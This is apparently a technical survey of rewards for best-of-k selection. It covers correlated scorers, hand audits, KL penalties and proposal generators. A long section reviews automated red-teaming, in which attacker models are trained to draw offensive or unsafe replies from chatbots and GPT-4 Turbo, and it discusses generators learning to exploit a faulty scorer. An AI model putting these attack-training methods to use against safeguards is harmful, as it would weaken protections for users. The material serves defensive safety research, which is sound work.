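A second scorer that makes the same mistakes as the first will also overrate the winner. In the opening example, let ρ be the correlation between the two scorers' errors. The winner's true quality is 1.25 for every ρ, but its average second score is 1.25 if ρ is 0, 1.87 if ρ is 0.5 and 2.50 if ρ is 1. At k = 16, the second score of a winner from an all-B group averages 1.77ρ. If the second score is used as the reward, an all-B group again gets a higher average reward than an all-A group once ρ exceeds 0.57.

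A model fitted to fresh data can repeat the first model's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which an analyst fits a straight line to the effects of a treatment whose level can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The line is accurate for nearly all the past data, but it predicts the best result at 1, where the true result is zero. Splitting the data doesn't help, because a line fitted to the other half would make the same prediction.

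Two scorers can share errors because they come from the same base model, follow the same rubric or rely on the same evidence. If both read only the generator's description of its results, a false description can mislead both. Re-running an attack or testing a proposal on a held-out benchmark provides different evidence. A designer can estimate ρ, the correlation between the two scorers' errors, by having people rate about a hundred winners and comparing each scorer's scores with those ratings. That gives a standard error of about 0.1, enough to tell a nearly independent scorer from a near copy.

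### Spending expensive evaluation on the leaders

A more accurate evaluator often takes too many resources to run on every attempt, but most attempts have little chance of being the best. In the opening example, suppose a perfect evaluator rates only the four attempts that the imperfect scorer ranks highest, and the principal uses the best of those. The expected quality of the winner rises from 1.25 to about 1.65. Evaluating all sixteen would give 1.77, so evaluating a quarter of the attempts recovers about three quarters of the quality lost to the imperfect scorer.

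Sending only the top-scoring attempt to the expensive evaluator gives an unbiased estimate of its quality and a better training reward, but it can't improve the choice unless the principal is willing to reject that attempt. Even with four finalists, an excellent attempt that the screening scorer badly underrates never reaches the expensive evaluator. If the generator has learned to exploit the screening scorer, all four finalists may be worthless. In some groups, also sending the evaluator one randomly chosen attempt from outside the top four would show how often the screening goes wrong.

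### Reducing k

A smaller k reduces the reward for error without requiring another scorer. In the example with two types, the share of type B in the best mixture falls from 64% at k = 4 to 14% at k = 2. However, a smaller k also reduces the reward for risks that really would improve the best output. A small k is therefore a sensible starting point when the scorer is new, but it is a poor permanent substitute for a better scorer.

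The designer can also reduce n, the number of attempts drawn in use. To choose n, the designer can draw a large pool of attempts at some held-out prompts, find the attempt that the scorer would pick at various values of n, and plot its independently measured quality. The best n is where this curve stops rising. Plotting the scorer's own scores can't show this point, because the expected top score never falls as n grows. The designer should repeat the measurement after training, since a generator that has learned to exploit the scorer will peak at a smaller n.

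### Penalising departure from the starting model

Many training methods subtract a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the trained generator and the starting model. The scorer is usually more reliable on outputs like those it has seen, so staying close to the starting model should avoid the scorer's worst mistakes. When Gao and colleagues varied this penalty, it worked like stopping training early. At any given divergence, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

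*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) identifies a more serious weakness. A KL penalty doesn't prevent over-optimisation if scoring errors have a heavy tail, meaning errors become rare only slowly as they get larger. Suppose training raises the probability of a certain output from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence is only 0.08, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16 sampling. If a fault in the scorer gives that output 1,000 points, the average score rises by ten with almost no penalty.

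The chi-squared divergence of the same change is 50, compared with 3.6 for best-of-16, which explains why Huang and colleagues use it. But a chi-squared penalty would be just as heavy if the one-in-a-million output were a brilliant attack. A cap on scores is a simpler precaution against extreme errors. With a maximum of 10 points, the faulty output could add at most 0.1 to the average score. Neither a penalty nor a cap corrects the scorer's mistakes on outputs that the starting model already produces often.

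### Auditing winners by hand

People should check winners, because a random sample of attempts understates how often the scorer picks a bad output. In the earlier example, one attempt in a hundred was worthless but got the top score. An auditor would find an error rate of 1% among random attempts, but 15% among the winners from groups of sixteen.

Small audits can detect common errors but can't measure their rate precisely. If 5% of winners are false, twenty checks have a 64% chance of finding at least one false winner, and sixty have a 95% chance. So finding no errors in twenty checks is only weak evidence that the scorer is sound. The checks also take skilled reviewers' time, and reviewers can miss the same faults as a judge if they see only the same summary.

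Auditors should check many prompts and look for exploits that recur across them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that sharing parameters across prompts suppresses exploits that work on only a few prompts and amplifies those that work on many. A minor fault that recurs across half the prompts may therefore deserve attention before a severe one that appears once.

UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* calls for research on better ways to detect when a reward model disagrees with held-out evaluations. For now, a trainer can record the auditors' verdicts at each checkpoint alongside the training score. The trainer should keep some verdicts out of the reward, since a generator trained on every audit can learn to satisfy the auditors too. If the training score keeps rising while auditors reject a growing share of winners, the trainer should return to an earlier checkpoint and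 fix the scorer before continuing.

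## Rewards for automated red-teaming

The right reward for automated red-teaming depends on how the results will be used. A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know the worst thing an attacker can make it do, in which case only the most serious finding matters. A team repairing the model needs a list of its distinct failures, so a second example of a known failure adds little. Training the model to resist attacks requires many successful attacks that differ from each other. The most common reward, which credits every successful attack, suits none of these purposes well.

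### Valuing a set of findings

Suppose four attacks on the same target lead to findings with severities of 9, 9, 4 and 2, and the first two are the same failure. Someone who needs only the worst finding would value the set at 9, which is what max@k measures. Someone compiling a list of failures would count each one once, for a coverage value of 9 + 4 + 2 = 15. Adding all four severities gives 24. If the red-teamer had repeated the first attack four times, the sum would have risen to 36, the maximum would have stayed at 9, and coverage would have fallen to 9.

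In training data, a repeat has some value, because a model may need several examples of a failure to learn to avoid it. But the repeat is probably worth less than the first example. One way to express this is to count the second copy at half its severity, the third at a third, and so on, which makes the set worth 19.5. The table shows each attack's marginal reward when k equals the group size:

| Objective | Value of the set | Each 9 | The 4 | The 2 |
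|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best finding | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coverage | 15 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Repeats discounted | 19.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Sum | 24 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

When two attacks tie by finding the same worst failure, neither gets any reward under the best-finding objective or the coverage objective. The sum gives both full reward, so training on it never discourages repetition. The discounted version is easy to compute. If m attacks in the group find the same failure, each gets the failure's severity divided by m.

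### Computing a coverage reward

As with max@k, a trainer can average coverage over every possible group of k attacks. If c_j of the G attacks find failure j, and that failure has severity s_j, the average is

coverage@k = Σ s_j · [1 − C(G − c_j, k)/C(G, k)]

The expression in brackets is the usual estimate of pass@k, applied to one failure at a time. In the example with k = 2, the three failures contribute 7.5, 2 and 1, for a total of 10.5.

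The centred advantage u − v, which compares groups that include an attack with groups of the same size that leave it out, also works for coverage because it needs only a value for each group:

| | Each 9 | The 4 | The 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus mean | +3.00 | −2.00 | −4.00 |
| Best of 2 | +1.67 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| Coverage, k = 2 | +1.00 | +0.33 | −2.33 |
| Coverage, k = 3 | −2.00 | +3.33 | +0.67 |

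Ordinary training and the best-of-two reward both discourage the attack that scored 4, while coverage encourages it. At k = 3, coverage also discourages both copies of the worst failure. This is correct because half of the attacks found that failure, and another copy would often replace a new one. If only one attack had found it, that attack would have received the largest advantage in the group.

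A larger k spreads the attacks more evenly across failures. Suppose the red-teamer can cause any of the three failures at will. At k = 1, coverage is highest when every attack aims at the failure of severity 9. At k = 4, the best split is about 50%, 34% and 17%, and at k = 16 it is 37%, 33% and 30%.

Deciding which findings are the same failure is hard. Two findings can reasonably count as the same if one fix would remove both, but nobody knows this during training, so a judge or a clustering method has to guess. If the labels are so fine that the two copies count as different failures, coverage becomes 24, the same as the sum, and rewording an old attack earns a full reward. If the labels are so coarse that all four findings merge, coverage becomes 9, the same as the best. Before training, a designer should have people label a sample of pairs and check how often the automatic labels agree.

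### Rewarding every successful attack

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained one language model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from another. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. A classifier estimated the probability p that a reply was offensive, and each question earned

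−log(1 − p)

with a separate KL penalty. The group of attacks doesn't enter into this reward, so k = 1. The reward also grows without limit as the classifier becomes more certain. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 earns another 2.3, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.9. Training therefore favours the replies that the classifier is surest about, which aren't necessarily the most harmful.

Before training, 3.7% of the model's half a million questions, or 18,444, drew offensive replies. Training with the weakest penalty raised the rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the same word. With a stronger penalty, the questions stayed more varied, but fewer of them drew offensive replies. Someone who wanted a list of failures might have learned more by sorting the 18,444 questions found before training than by training the model.

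*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) describes a red-teaming generator whose reward included the diversity of prompts within each batch. When the researchers removed that term, the generator produced a very narrow range of prompts, whether it was trained to elicit toxic output or false statements.

### Novelty bonuses

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, compare each attack with everything the generator has written before. Their reward for an attack x is

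R − β·KL − λ₀·log π(x) + λ₁·B₁(x) + λ₂·B₂(x)

R measures how toxic the target's response is, and the KL term keeps the attack close to natural language. The term −λ₀·log π(x) is an entropy bonus. B₁ falls as the attack shares more short word sequences with earlier attacks, and B₂ falls as its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, gets closer to the embeddings of those attacks. The weights β, λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ are hyperparameters.

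The entropy bonus can't prevent repetition by itself, because a generator can sample at random from a few attacks it has already found. The two novelty terms shrink each time an attack recurs, so training keeps pushing the generator toward new attacks. Hong and colleagues also considered raising the KL penalty, but found that this increased variety while greatly reducing the attacks' success.

They tested the method with a small red-teamer based on GPT-2. On a text-continuation task, it drew about as many toxic responses as ordinary reinforcement learning and produced more varied attacks. Against models that follow instructions, its attacks were both more successful and more varied. These measurements cover every attack generated during training, not just those from the finished generator. That makes sense for a team compiling a list of attacks, since it will use the ones found during the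 search. The results are less informative for someone who wants to run the trained generator on another target.

Like other diversity bonuses, these terms can reward a harmless attack just for being new. *CDE* (2025), which covers reinforcement learning for language models generally, warns that simply adding a curiosity bonus can make training unstable. Its method limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward, so an attempt with zero reward gets no bonus.

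### Choosing the goal separately from the attack

A red-teamer can also get variety from its instructions. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, first have a language model produce a large set of goals, each with its own criterion for success. They then train an attacker to achieve whichever goal it receives. The attacker makes several attacks in a row on the same goal, and each one earns

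R = success × similarity to example × difference from earlier attacks × brevity

The similarity term applies only to the first attack and keeps it close to a sample attack for the same goal. The difference term applies to later attacks and equals one minus the similarity to the closest earlier attack. In the full version, the researchers remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so the term measures differences in style. The brevity term never falls below 0.5, because a factor near zero would bring the whole reward close to zero.

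Multiplying the success and novelty scores makes it hard to get a high reward by doing well on only one of them. Suppose one attack has a success score of 0.9 and a novelty score of 0.1, a second has 0.6 and 0.5, and a third fails completely but has a novelty score of 1. Adding the scores gives rewards of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, so the failed attack does as well as the first, which succeeds but is barely new. Multiplying them gives 0.09, 0.30 and 0.

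Beutel and colleagues compared methods by trying to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe content. The figures are averages over ten attacks per goal, and higher diversity means less similar attacks:

| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus of Hong and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
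| Separate goals, single attacks | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attacks | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| The same, rewarding differences in style | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

With the novelty bonus, success varied widely across three trained versions (a spread of 0.42). The attacks also looked fairly uniform to a human reader, despite their higher measured diversity.

Success fell by 10 to 17 points when the attacker made several varied attacks, but this matters little to someone who will use only the best one. When Beutel and colleagues counted only the most effective of the ten attacks for each goal, training for success alone and training for several varied attacks both reached 100% success. The two methods therefore look the same on a yes-or-no measure after ten attempts, although training for success alone produces nearly the same attack every time.

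The attackers also mostly ignored their assigned goals. The version trained on single attacks met the criterion for its goal 15% of the time, and those trained on several attacks did so only 3% of the time. This is probably because the researchers averaged the goal's criterion with a general measure of unsafe content, so an attack that ignored the goal could still earn half of the success score. Multiplying the two would have prevented this, but would have made rewards rarer early in training. In a second task, where the goal's criterion was the only measure of success, the trained attackers achieved their goals 32% to 42% of the time.

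### Red-teamers trained in 2026

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) extend explicit goals to ones that the attacker never saw in training. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO. In their preferred version, a badly formatted output earned −0.2, a well-formatted attack that failed earned 0, and a successful one earned 1. A language model judged success using questions written for each goal.

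On unseen goals, the trained model succeeded 37.8% of the time on average, compared with 20.9% before training. The true gain may be smaller, because the version that the researchers selected on validation data reached only 29.4%. The 37.8% comes from another version, trained against a different target, and every result comes from a single run.

Successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more diverse than those from the best trained models. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a term that rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed set generated by the untrained model. In one configuration, this raised both diversity and success on unseen goals, with a small loss on familiar ones. In another, which had been the best without the term, training collapsed and the attacks rarely succeeded.

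They couldn't explain the collapse, but the size of the rewards may have contributed. For these runs, their appendix lists a reward of 0.2 for a successful attack, while the main text gives 1. The appendix also weights the diversity term equally. If 0.2 is correct, an unusual attack that failed could earn more than a familiar one that succeeded. With a fixed reference set, a generator could also move away from the whole set and then repeat a single new attack indefinitely.

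In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained attackers and defenders together. They rewarded the attacker for the target's response and for the quality of the attacker's prompt, and normalised each score separately so that neither dominated. Their best attacker succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 90% and 91% of the goals in two benchmarks, up from about 60% before training, but its attacks converged on a narrow set of framings. An entropy bonus improved diversity slightly and was difficult to tune. Another method kept the choice of individual words unpredictable but did not change the dominant strategy.

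After training against the larger of two attackers, the defender's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on one benchmark and from 23.7% to 1.7% on another, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's limited range could explain the smaller drop. They propose rewarding strategies that are new to the group or to the training run, but didn't test this.

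### How attacks narrow during training

Two studies from November 2026 measured this narrowing and looked for its cause. In the first, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender, rewarding it only for success. Tava measured variety by attack diversity retention, which is the average distance between attacks on the same goal divided by its value before training. After 24 attacker updates, retention had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%, and one family of strategies grew from 14% of successful attacks to 63%.

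Some of the fall reflects longer attacks, which tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, retention was between 0.68 and 0.72. Variety still declined, but it's no longer clear that the loss reached the study's threshold of a quarter.

The second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), examined several possible causes of the narrowing. Attacks narrowed sooner against a fixed defender than against one that was also learning, with retention of 0.50 and 0.89 respectively after 12 iterations. By 24 iterations the gap had nearly closed, at 0.52 and 0.55. This counts against the explanation that attacks narrow because the defender learns to block the others, since a fixed defender should then have prevented the narrowing. Halving the attacker's learning rate delayed the fall and left retention at 0.71.

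The evidence suggests that the reward reduces the variety of attacks. Successful attacks were less varied than attacks in general at every update examined. By the end of training with a learning defender, more than 80% of attacks began with the same few words. Those attacks succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. Ordinary training compares each attack with the group's average, here about 60%, so it steadily discourages the alternatives, even though they work more than half the time and a team compiling a list of failures would want to keep them.

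The evidence for this account is correlational. Tava didn't change the reward to see whether the narrowing stopped, and each condition had only one run. The common attacks may also have succeeded more often partly because the attacker had practised them more.

With a learning defender, the last sixteen iterations did little to improve the best of eight attacks. At least one of the eight succeeded on 24 of 26 test goals by the eighth iteration, when retention was still 1.1, and on all 26 by the twenty-fourth, when variety had halved.

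### Training on max@k directly

None of the red-teamers described here was trained on max@k. Their rewards are computed for one attack at a time, and any comparison with other attacks measures novelty, not whether the new attack is better than the best so far. Other teams may have tried training red-teamers on max@k, but the case for it currently rests on theory and on results from mathematics, programming and puzzles.

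Training on max@k would probably have slowed the narrowing in these experiments, because it shifts the updates toward goals where few attacks succeed. But with 0-or-1 scores, it doesn't favour a second kind of attack on the same goal over a repeat of the first. Once most groups contain a success, these scores are therefore too coarse, and the judge needs to grade severity for training to keep searching for worse outcomes.

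### Recommended rewards and measurements

Training to find the single worst failure should use the centred, undivided max@k advantage on graded severity, without a novelty bonus, since a new but mild failure has no value for this purpose. Evaluation should report max@n at the real n, using severities that an independent judge or a person has checked, along with the share of winning attacks that reviewers confirmed.

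The coverage reward with k below G is the one to use when the goal is a list of distinct failures. If the search runs over many batches, failures from earlier batches should count as already present in every group, so that finding one again earns nothing unless the new example is more severe. Teams should report the number of distinct confirmed failures as a curve against the number of attacks, because a total depends heavily on how long the search ran. To show whether training was worthwhile, they should include the same curve for the untrained generator, given as much computing time as the trained one used for training and search combined. Readers also need to know how the team decided that two findings were the same, and how often people agreed with those decisions.

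When the attacks will be used as training data, a suitable reward for each successful attack is its severity divided by the number of attacks in the group that found the same failure. Goals should be spread across the prompts, and an attack should earn a reward only if it achieves its assigned goal. When failures are hard to sort into kinds, multiplying the reward by a novelty term is a reasonable alternative to dividing by the count. The main measurement is the defended model's failure rate on attacks from other sources, since a defender can do well against its own attacker and still be vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks. Its refusal rate on harmless requests should also be reported, because a model that refuses everything would have a failure rate of zero.

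For any of these purposes, diversity should be measured over successful attacks only. Untrained prompting was the most diverse method in Beutel and colleagues' comparison, but it succeeded only 1% of the time. Comparing attacks of similar length removes one source of error, and measuring the share of attacks in the largest strategy family can reveal repetition that doesn't show up in the average distance between attacks. Several training runs are also necessary, because two of Tava's runs had identical settings for their first two iterations and their diversity retention still differed by 0.16 at that stage.

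## Rewards for proposal generators and for attempts made in sequence

A proposal generator drafts research ideas, designs or changes to a program, and the principal carries out the best of them. Evaluating a proposal usually requires an experiment, which takes far more resources than writing the proposal. One excellent proposal can justify many failed experiments. Each result can also guide the next attempt, so it often makes sense to draft proposals in sequence instead of all at once.

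Suppose an experiment costs $1, and each proposal has a 1% chance of being worth $500 and is otherwise worth nothing. Testing a hundred proposals together costs $100 and finds a good one 63% of the time, for an expected net gain of $217. Testing them one at a time and stopping at the first success finds a good one just as often but takes only 63 experiments on average, which raises the expected net gain to $254. This saving comes entirely from stopping early, and a generator that also uses early results to write better proposals can gain more.

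### Experiments with human groups

Most early brainstorming experiments measured the number of ideas or their average quality. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, looked at the best ideas instead, because a company develops only a few. They asked 44 students, in groups of four, to think of new products for the student market. Each group tried both working together for 30 minutes and working alone for 10 minutes before working together for 20. Separate panels rated the 443 ideas from 1 to 10 for business value and for how likely students would be to buy the product.

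| | Business value, alone first | Business value, together | Purchase intent, alone first | Purchase intent, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ideas | 4.79 | 4.52 | 4.93 | 4.58 |
| Five best ideas | 6.03 | 5.18 | 6.20 | 5.30 |
| Five ideas the group chose | 4.63 | 4.77 | 4.95 | 4.63 |

Having group members work alone first raised the average business value of their ideas by only 0.27 points, but it raised the value of the five best ideas by 0.85. One reason is that these groups produced 28 ideas on average, compared with 12 for groups that worked together throughout.

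The groups then lost most of this advantage when they selected their best ideas. The five ideas they picked were rated about the same as their average idea, and the difference in business value between the two arrangements was no longer significant. The correlation between a group's ranking of its ideas and the panels' ranking was below 0.2, and improving a generator does little for a principal whose scorer is this weak.

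Girotra and colleagues also tested the common advice to build on other people's ideas. Judges counted how many features, such as product type and main benefit, each idea shared with the one just before it. Ideas that shared more features were no better, and on one measure they were worse. But nobody had tested the earlier ideas or told the group how good they were. Building on an earlier attempt should help more when the generator has a measured result to work from.

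### Choosing the next attempt after seeing the last

Poiani and colleagues analyse the value of seeing earlier results. In their simplest example, a generator has two tries and only the better result counts. A safe option gives a reward of 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. A risky option gives 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise.

| Plan | Expected best |
|---|---|
| Two independent tries from the best random mixture | 0.530 |
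| One try of each option, fixed in advance | 0.5875 |
| Safe option first, then the risky one only if the first try paid | 0.6075 |

The first plan is ordinary best-of-n, with a 62% chance of choosing the safe option on each try. The last plan does better than the second because of the one case in ten when the safe option fails, where a second safe try adds 0.45 on average and the gamble adds only 0.25. If the safe option has already succeeded, repeating it adds nothing and the gamble adds 0.125 on average. Starting with the gamble gives only 0.5875, because the safe option is the best second try whenever the gamble fails, so the first result never changes the plan.

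The gap between adaptive and fixed plans can be larger with more tries. Poiani and colleagues construct cases in which the best adaptive plan's expected reward is about 1.24 times that of the best plan fixed in advance, and their proof doesn't rule out larger gaps. In a rescaled version with 100 tries, the safe option gives a reward of 1 on one try in 100, and the risky option gives 50 on one try in 10,000. Before any success, a safe try adds 0.01 on average and a risky one adds 0.005. After a safe success, another safe try adds nothing, so the generator should switch to the risky option. This adaptive plan has an expected best reward of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the best fixed plan, which uses about 70 safe tries and 30 risky ones.

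#### What the generator needs to remember

Poiani and colleagues prove that, to follow the best plan, a generator needs to know only its current position, the best score from earlier attempts and the running total within the current attempt. For example, a generator on its last attempt with a running total of 0 or 1 might have to choose between adding 0.5 for certain and adding 1 with probability 0.25.

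| Best so far | Running total | Average gain, safe | Average gain, gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

The gamble is right in the first and third cases and wrong in the second. Deciding correctly requires both the best score so far and the running total, because the first two cases have the same best score and the last two have the same running total. A proposal that is scored only when complete has no running total, so only the best score so far matters.

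This result assumes that the generator already has the correct odds for every option, so an earlier failure adds no information. A real proposal generator can rarely predict which approaches will work, and a failed experiment may be its best evidence. Its prompt should therefore include earlier proposals and their results as well as the best score.

#### Why learning takes more data

Learning a nearly optimal plan for k tries takes about k times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose two options each succeed about once in k tries, and one has a success rate higher by ε/k. The difference hardly matters on a single try, but over k tries it adds up to about ε. The number of samples needed to tell two small success rates apart is roughly the rate divided by the square of the difference:

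(1/k) / (ε/k)² = k/ε²

Poiani and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for tasks with many steps and give an algorithm that matches it when ε is small. They assume the learner can sample any situation directly, so a generator that has to reach a situation before learning about it may need even more data.

Computing the optimal plan can also be intractable, even when the odds are known. Rounding the scores to a grid makes a nearly optimal plan feasible to compute, so a generator should perform almost as well when given rounded scores.

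### Paying for improvement over the best so far

Let M_t be the best score before attempt t, with M₁ the score of whatever the principal already has. A simple reward for attempt t is the amount by which it raises the record:

max(0, r_t − M_t)

Over a whole sequence, these rewards add up to the final best score minus M₁, so a generator that maximises their total also maximises the final best score. If two proposals are equally good, the first gets the full reward and the second gets nothing, whereas in a parallel group neither would get a marginal reward.

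The improvements add up to the final best score, but rewarding each attempt only for its own improvement can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a generator has two attempts. It can start with a proposal that scores 0.5, which the second attempt can't improve on, or with a diagnostic test that scores 0 but reveals how to write a proposal that scores 0.9. The first attempt earns 0.5 for the proposal and nothing for the test, so training favours the proposal, and the final best score is 0.5 instead of 0.9.

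The policy gradient provides the correction. An attempt can affect later scores but not earlier ones, so its reward should be the sum of all improvements from that point on:

final best − M_t

Here M_t is a valid baseline, because attempt t can't change it. For a sequence that starts from M₁ = 0, the two rules give:

| Attempt | Score | Own improvement | With later gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
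| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The second attempt now earns 0.3 whether or not its failure helped lead to the third attempt. Over many sequences, useful failures earn more than useless ones, but the signal in any one sequence is noisy. A trainer can reduce the noise by sampling several versions of an attempt from the same history, continuing each one to the end and comparing the final best scores. This requires many more experiments when every score comes from an experiment.

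Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, which can bring the original problem back. With a discount of 10% per attempt, a diagnostic test that leads to a score of 0.9 six attempts later receives only 0.48, less than the solid proposal. For a short sequence with a fixed number of attempts, not discounting is safer.

The starting point for measuring improvement must also stay constant. If the trainer rewards only the improvement from a first draft to a second, drafts scoring 0.2 and 0.8 receive a reward of 0.6, while drafts scoring 0.7 and 0.9 receive 0.2, so training favours weak first drafts. Also rewarding the first draft for its improvement over M₁ removes this incentive.

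When the scorer is imperfect, new records tend to be overestimated, an effect known as the winner's curse. If scoring errors are normal with a standard deviation of σ, submitting the same proposal a second time earns an average reward of 0.56σ. A lucky score can also prevent later proposals from earning a reward even when they are better. When a proposal appears to set a record, the trainer should rescore both it and the previous best on fresh data and reward the difference, even if it is negative.

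Many systems make a batch of attempts from the same starting point in each round. In the last round, scores below the record M have no value, so the trainer can raise them all to M and compute the centred advantage u − v as usual. For four proposals scoring 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, with k = 2 and a record of 0.6, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.3. If the record were 0.95, all four advantages would be zero. As a search progresses and records become rare, this reward provides less to learn from.

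### Training on one problem to find one solution

TTT-Discover, a method that Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, introduced, keeps a learning signal even when no attempt sets a record. It trains a generator on a single problem while the generator is trying to solve it, and returns only the best solution found. The objective is

J(θ) = E_s[ log E_a[ exp(β(s)·R(s, a)) ] ]

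where θ stands for the generator's parameters, s is the earlier solution that an attempt starts from, a is the attempt and R is its score. When β is small, maximising J is close to maximising the average score. As β grows, the highest scores dominate. So the method trains the generator for its best attempt, though without choosing a particular k. Each attempt gets the weight

w(a) = exp(β(s)·R(s, a)) / E[exp(β(s)·R(s, a))]

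and its advantage is w − 1, less the usual KL penalty.

A fixed β worked poorly because large values made early training unstable and small values left almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore choose β separately for each starting solution, so that the weighted attempts have a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69, from the unweighted ones. For comparison, best-of-four sampling has a divergence of 0.64.

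If the scores in a large group are normally distributed, this rule gives an average attempt an advantage of −0.5, an attempt one standard deviation above the mean +0.6, and an attempt two standard deviations above it +4.3. Only about the top 28% of attempts get a positive advantage. Like dividing by a standard deviation, the rule removes the scale of the scores, so a tiny improvement late in the search counts as much as a large one early on. The rule therefore works better with an exact scorer, such as one that computes a mathematical bound, than with a noisy judge.

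The method also chooses which earlier solutions to build on. It values each solution by the best score among the attempts that started from it, or by its own score if none have, and adds a bonus for high-ranking solutions that few attempts have started from. A mediocre solution that led to an excellent one therefore gets credit for it, but only in the choice of starting points. The training objective still rewards each attempt only for its own score, so the generator gets no direct reward for a failure that informs later attempts.

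Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. For each problem, they made 50 updates with 512 attempts per update, which cost about $500. They compared the result with the best of 25,600 independent attempts from the original model.

| Problem | Previous best | Best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
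| First autocorrelation bound (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation bound (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Matrix program on an H100 chip, microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder fishing-net contest, points | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

The improvements vary a lot in size. The program for the H100 chip ran 15% faster than the best human entry, while the contest program won by 65 points out of 567,000. On a second chip-programming task, the method did not significantly beat the best human entry. On the Erdős problem, independent sampling alone beat the previous record.

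To find out which parts of the method mattered, Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed them one at a time on the H100 task. These times come from their own evaluator, so they differ slightly from the contest results:

| Training | Starting solution | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover objective | Chosen from earlier attempts | 1,203 |
| The same, with β fixed at 2 | Chosen from earlier attempts | 1,484 |
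| Average score | Chosen from earlier attempts | 1,986 |
| None | Chosen from earlier attempts | 2,061 |
| TTT-Discover objective | Always the same | 5,274 |
| Average score | Always the same | 5,329 |
| None | Always the same | 5,352 |

Most of the gain comes from building on earlier solutions, which cuts the best time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds without any training. Adding training on the average score improves this only slightly, but training for the best attempt reduces the time to 1,203 microseconds. Training for the best attempt barely helps when every attempt starts from the same place. These are single best results on one task, so small differences mean little. The large differences suggest that a designer should let attempts build on each other before changing the training objective.

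*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) reports that on programming tasks with detailed scores, one or two updates worked best, and further training made the generator too narrow. The paper attributes the difference from TTT-Discover to how often attempts receive a useful score. But it also used ordinary GRPO, which trains for the average score, with only 320 attempts and no reuse of earlier solutions, and any of these could explain the early peak. The paper states that TTT-Discover lacks a comparison with best-of-n at equal compute. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did compare the two with equal numbers of attempts, but they didn't count the compute spent on updates.

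In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model proposes a high-level change to an existing solution, and a larger model with fixed parameters writes the new version. Training only the small model during the search takes less compute than updating the large one. The drawback is that a good idea gets a low reward if the larger model implements it badly.

### Automated alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), rely on selection alone, without training their automated researchers for the work. These researchers are agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that propose ways of training smaller models to stop behaving badly. The agents learn from earlier attempts only by reading notes, a shared forum and a leaderboard, and the principal picks the best method at the end.

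The study covered ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew which benchmarks would be used but never saw the test questions. Another benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

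Each method was scored by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each benchmark, combined across benchmarks as a geometric mean. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary average. This is a sensible way to choose a method that works broadly, but it would be less useful as a training reward, because a method that fails on only one benchmark gets the same score as one that does nothing.

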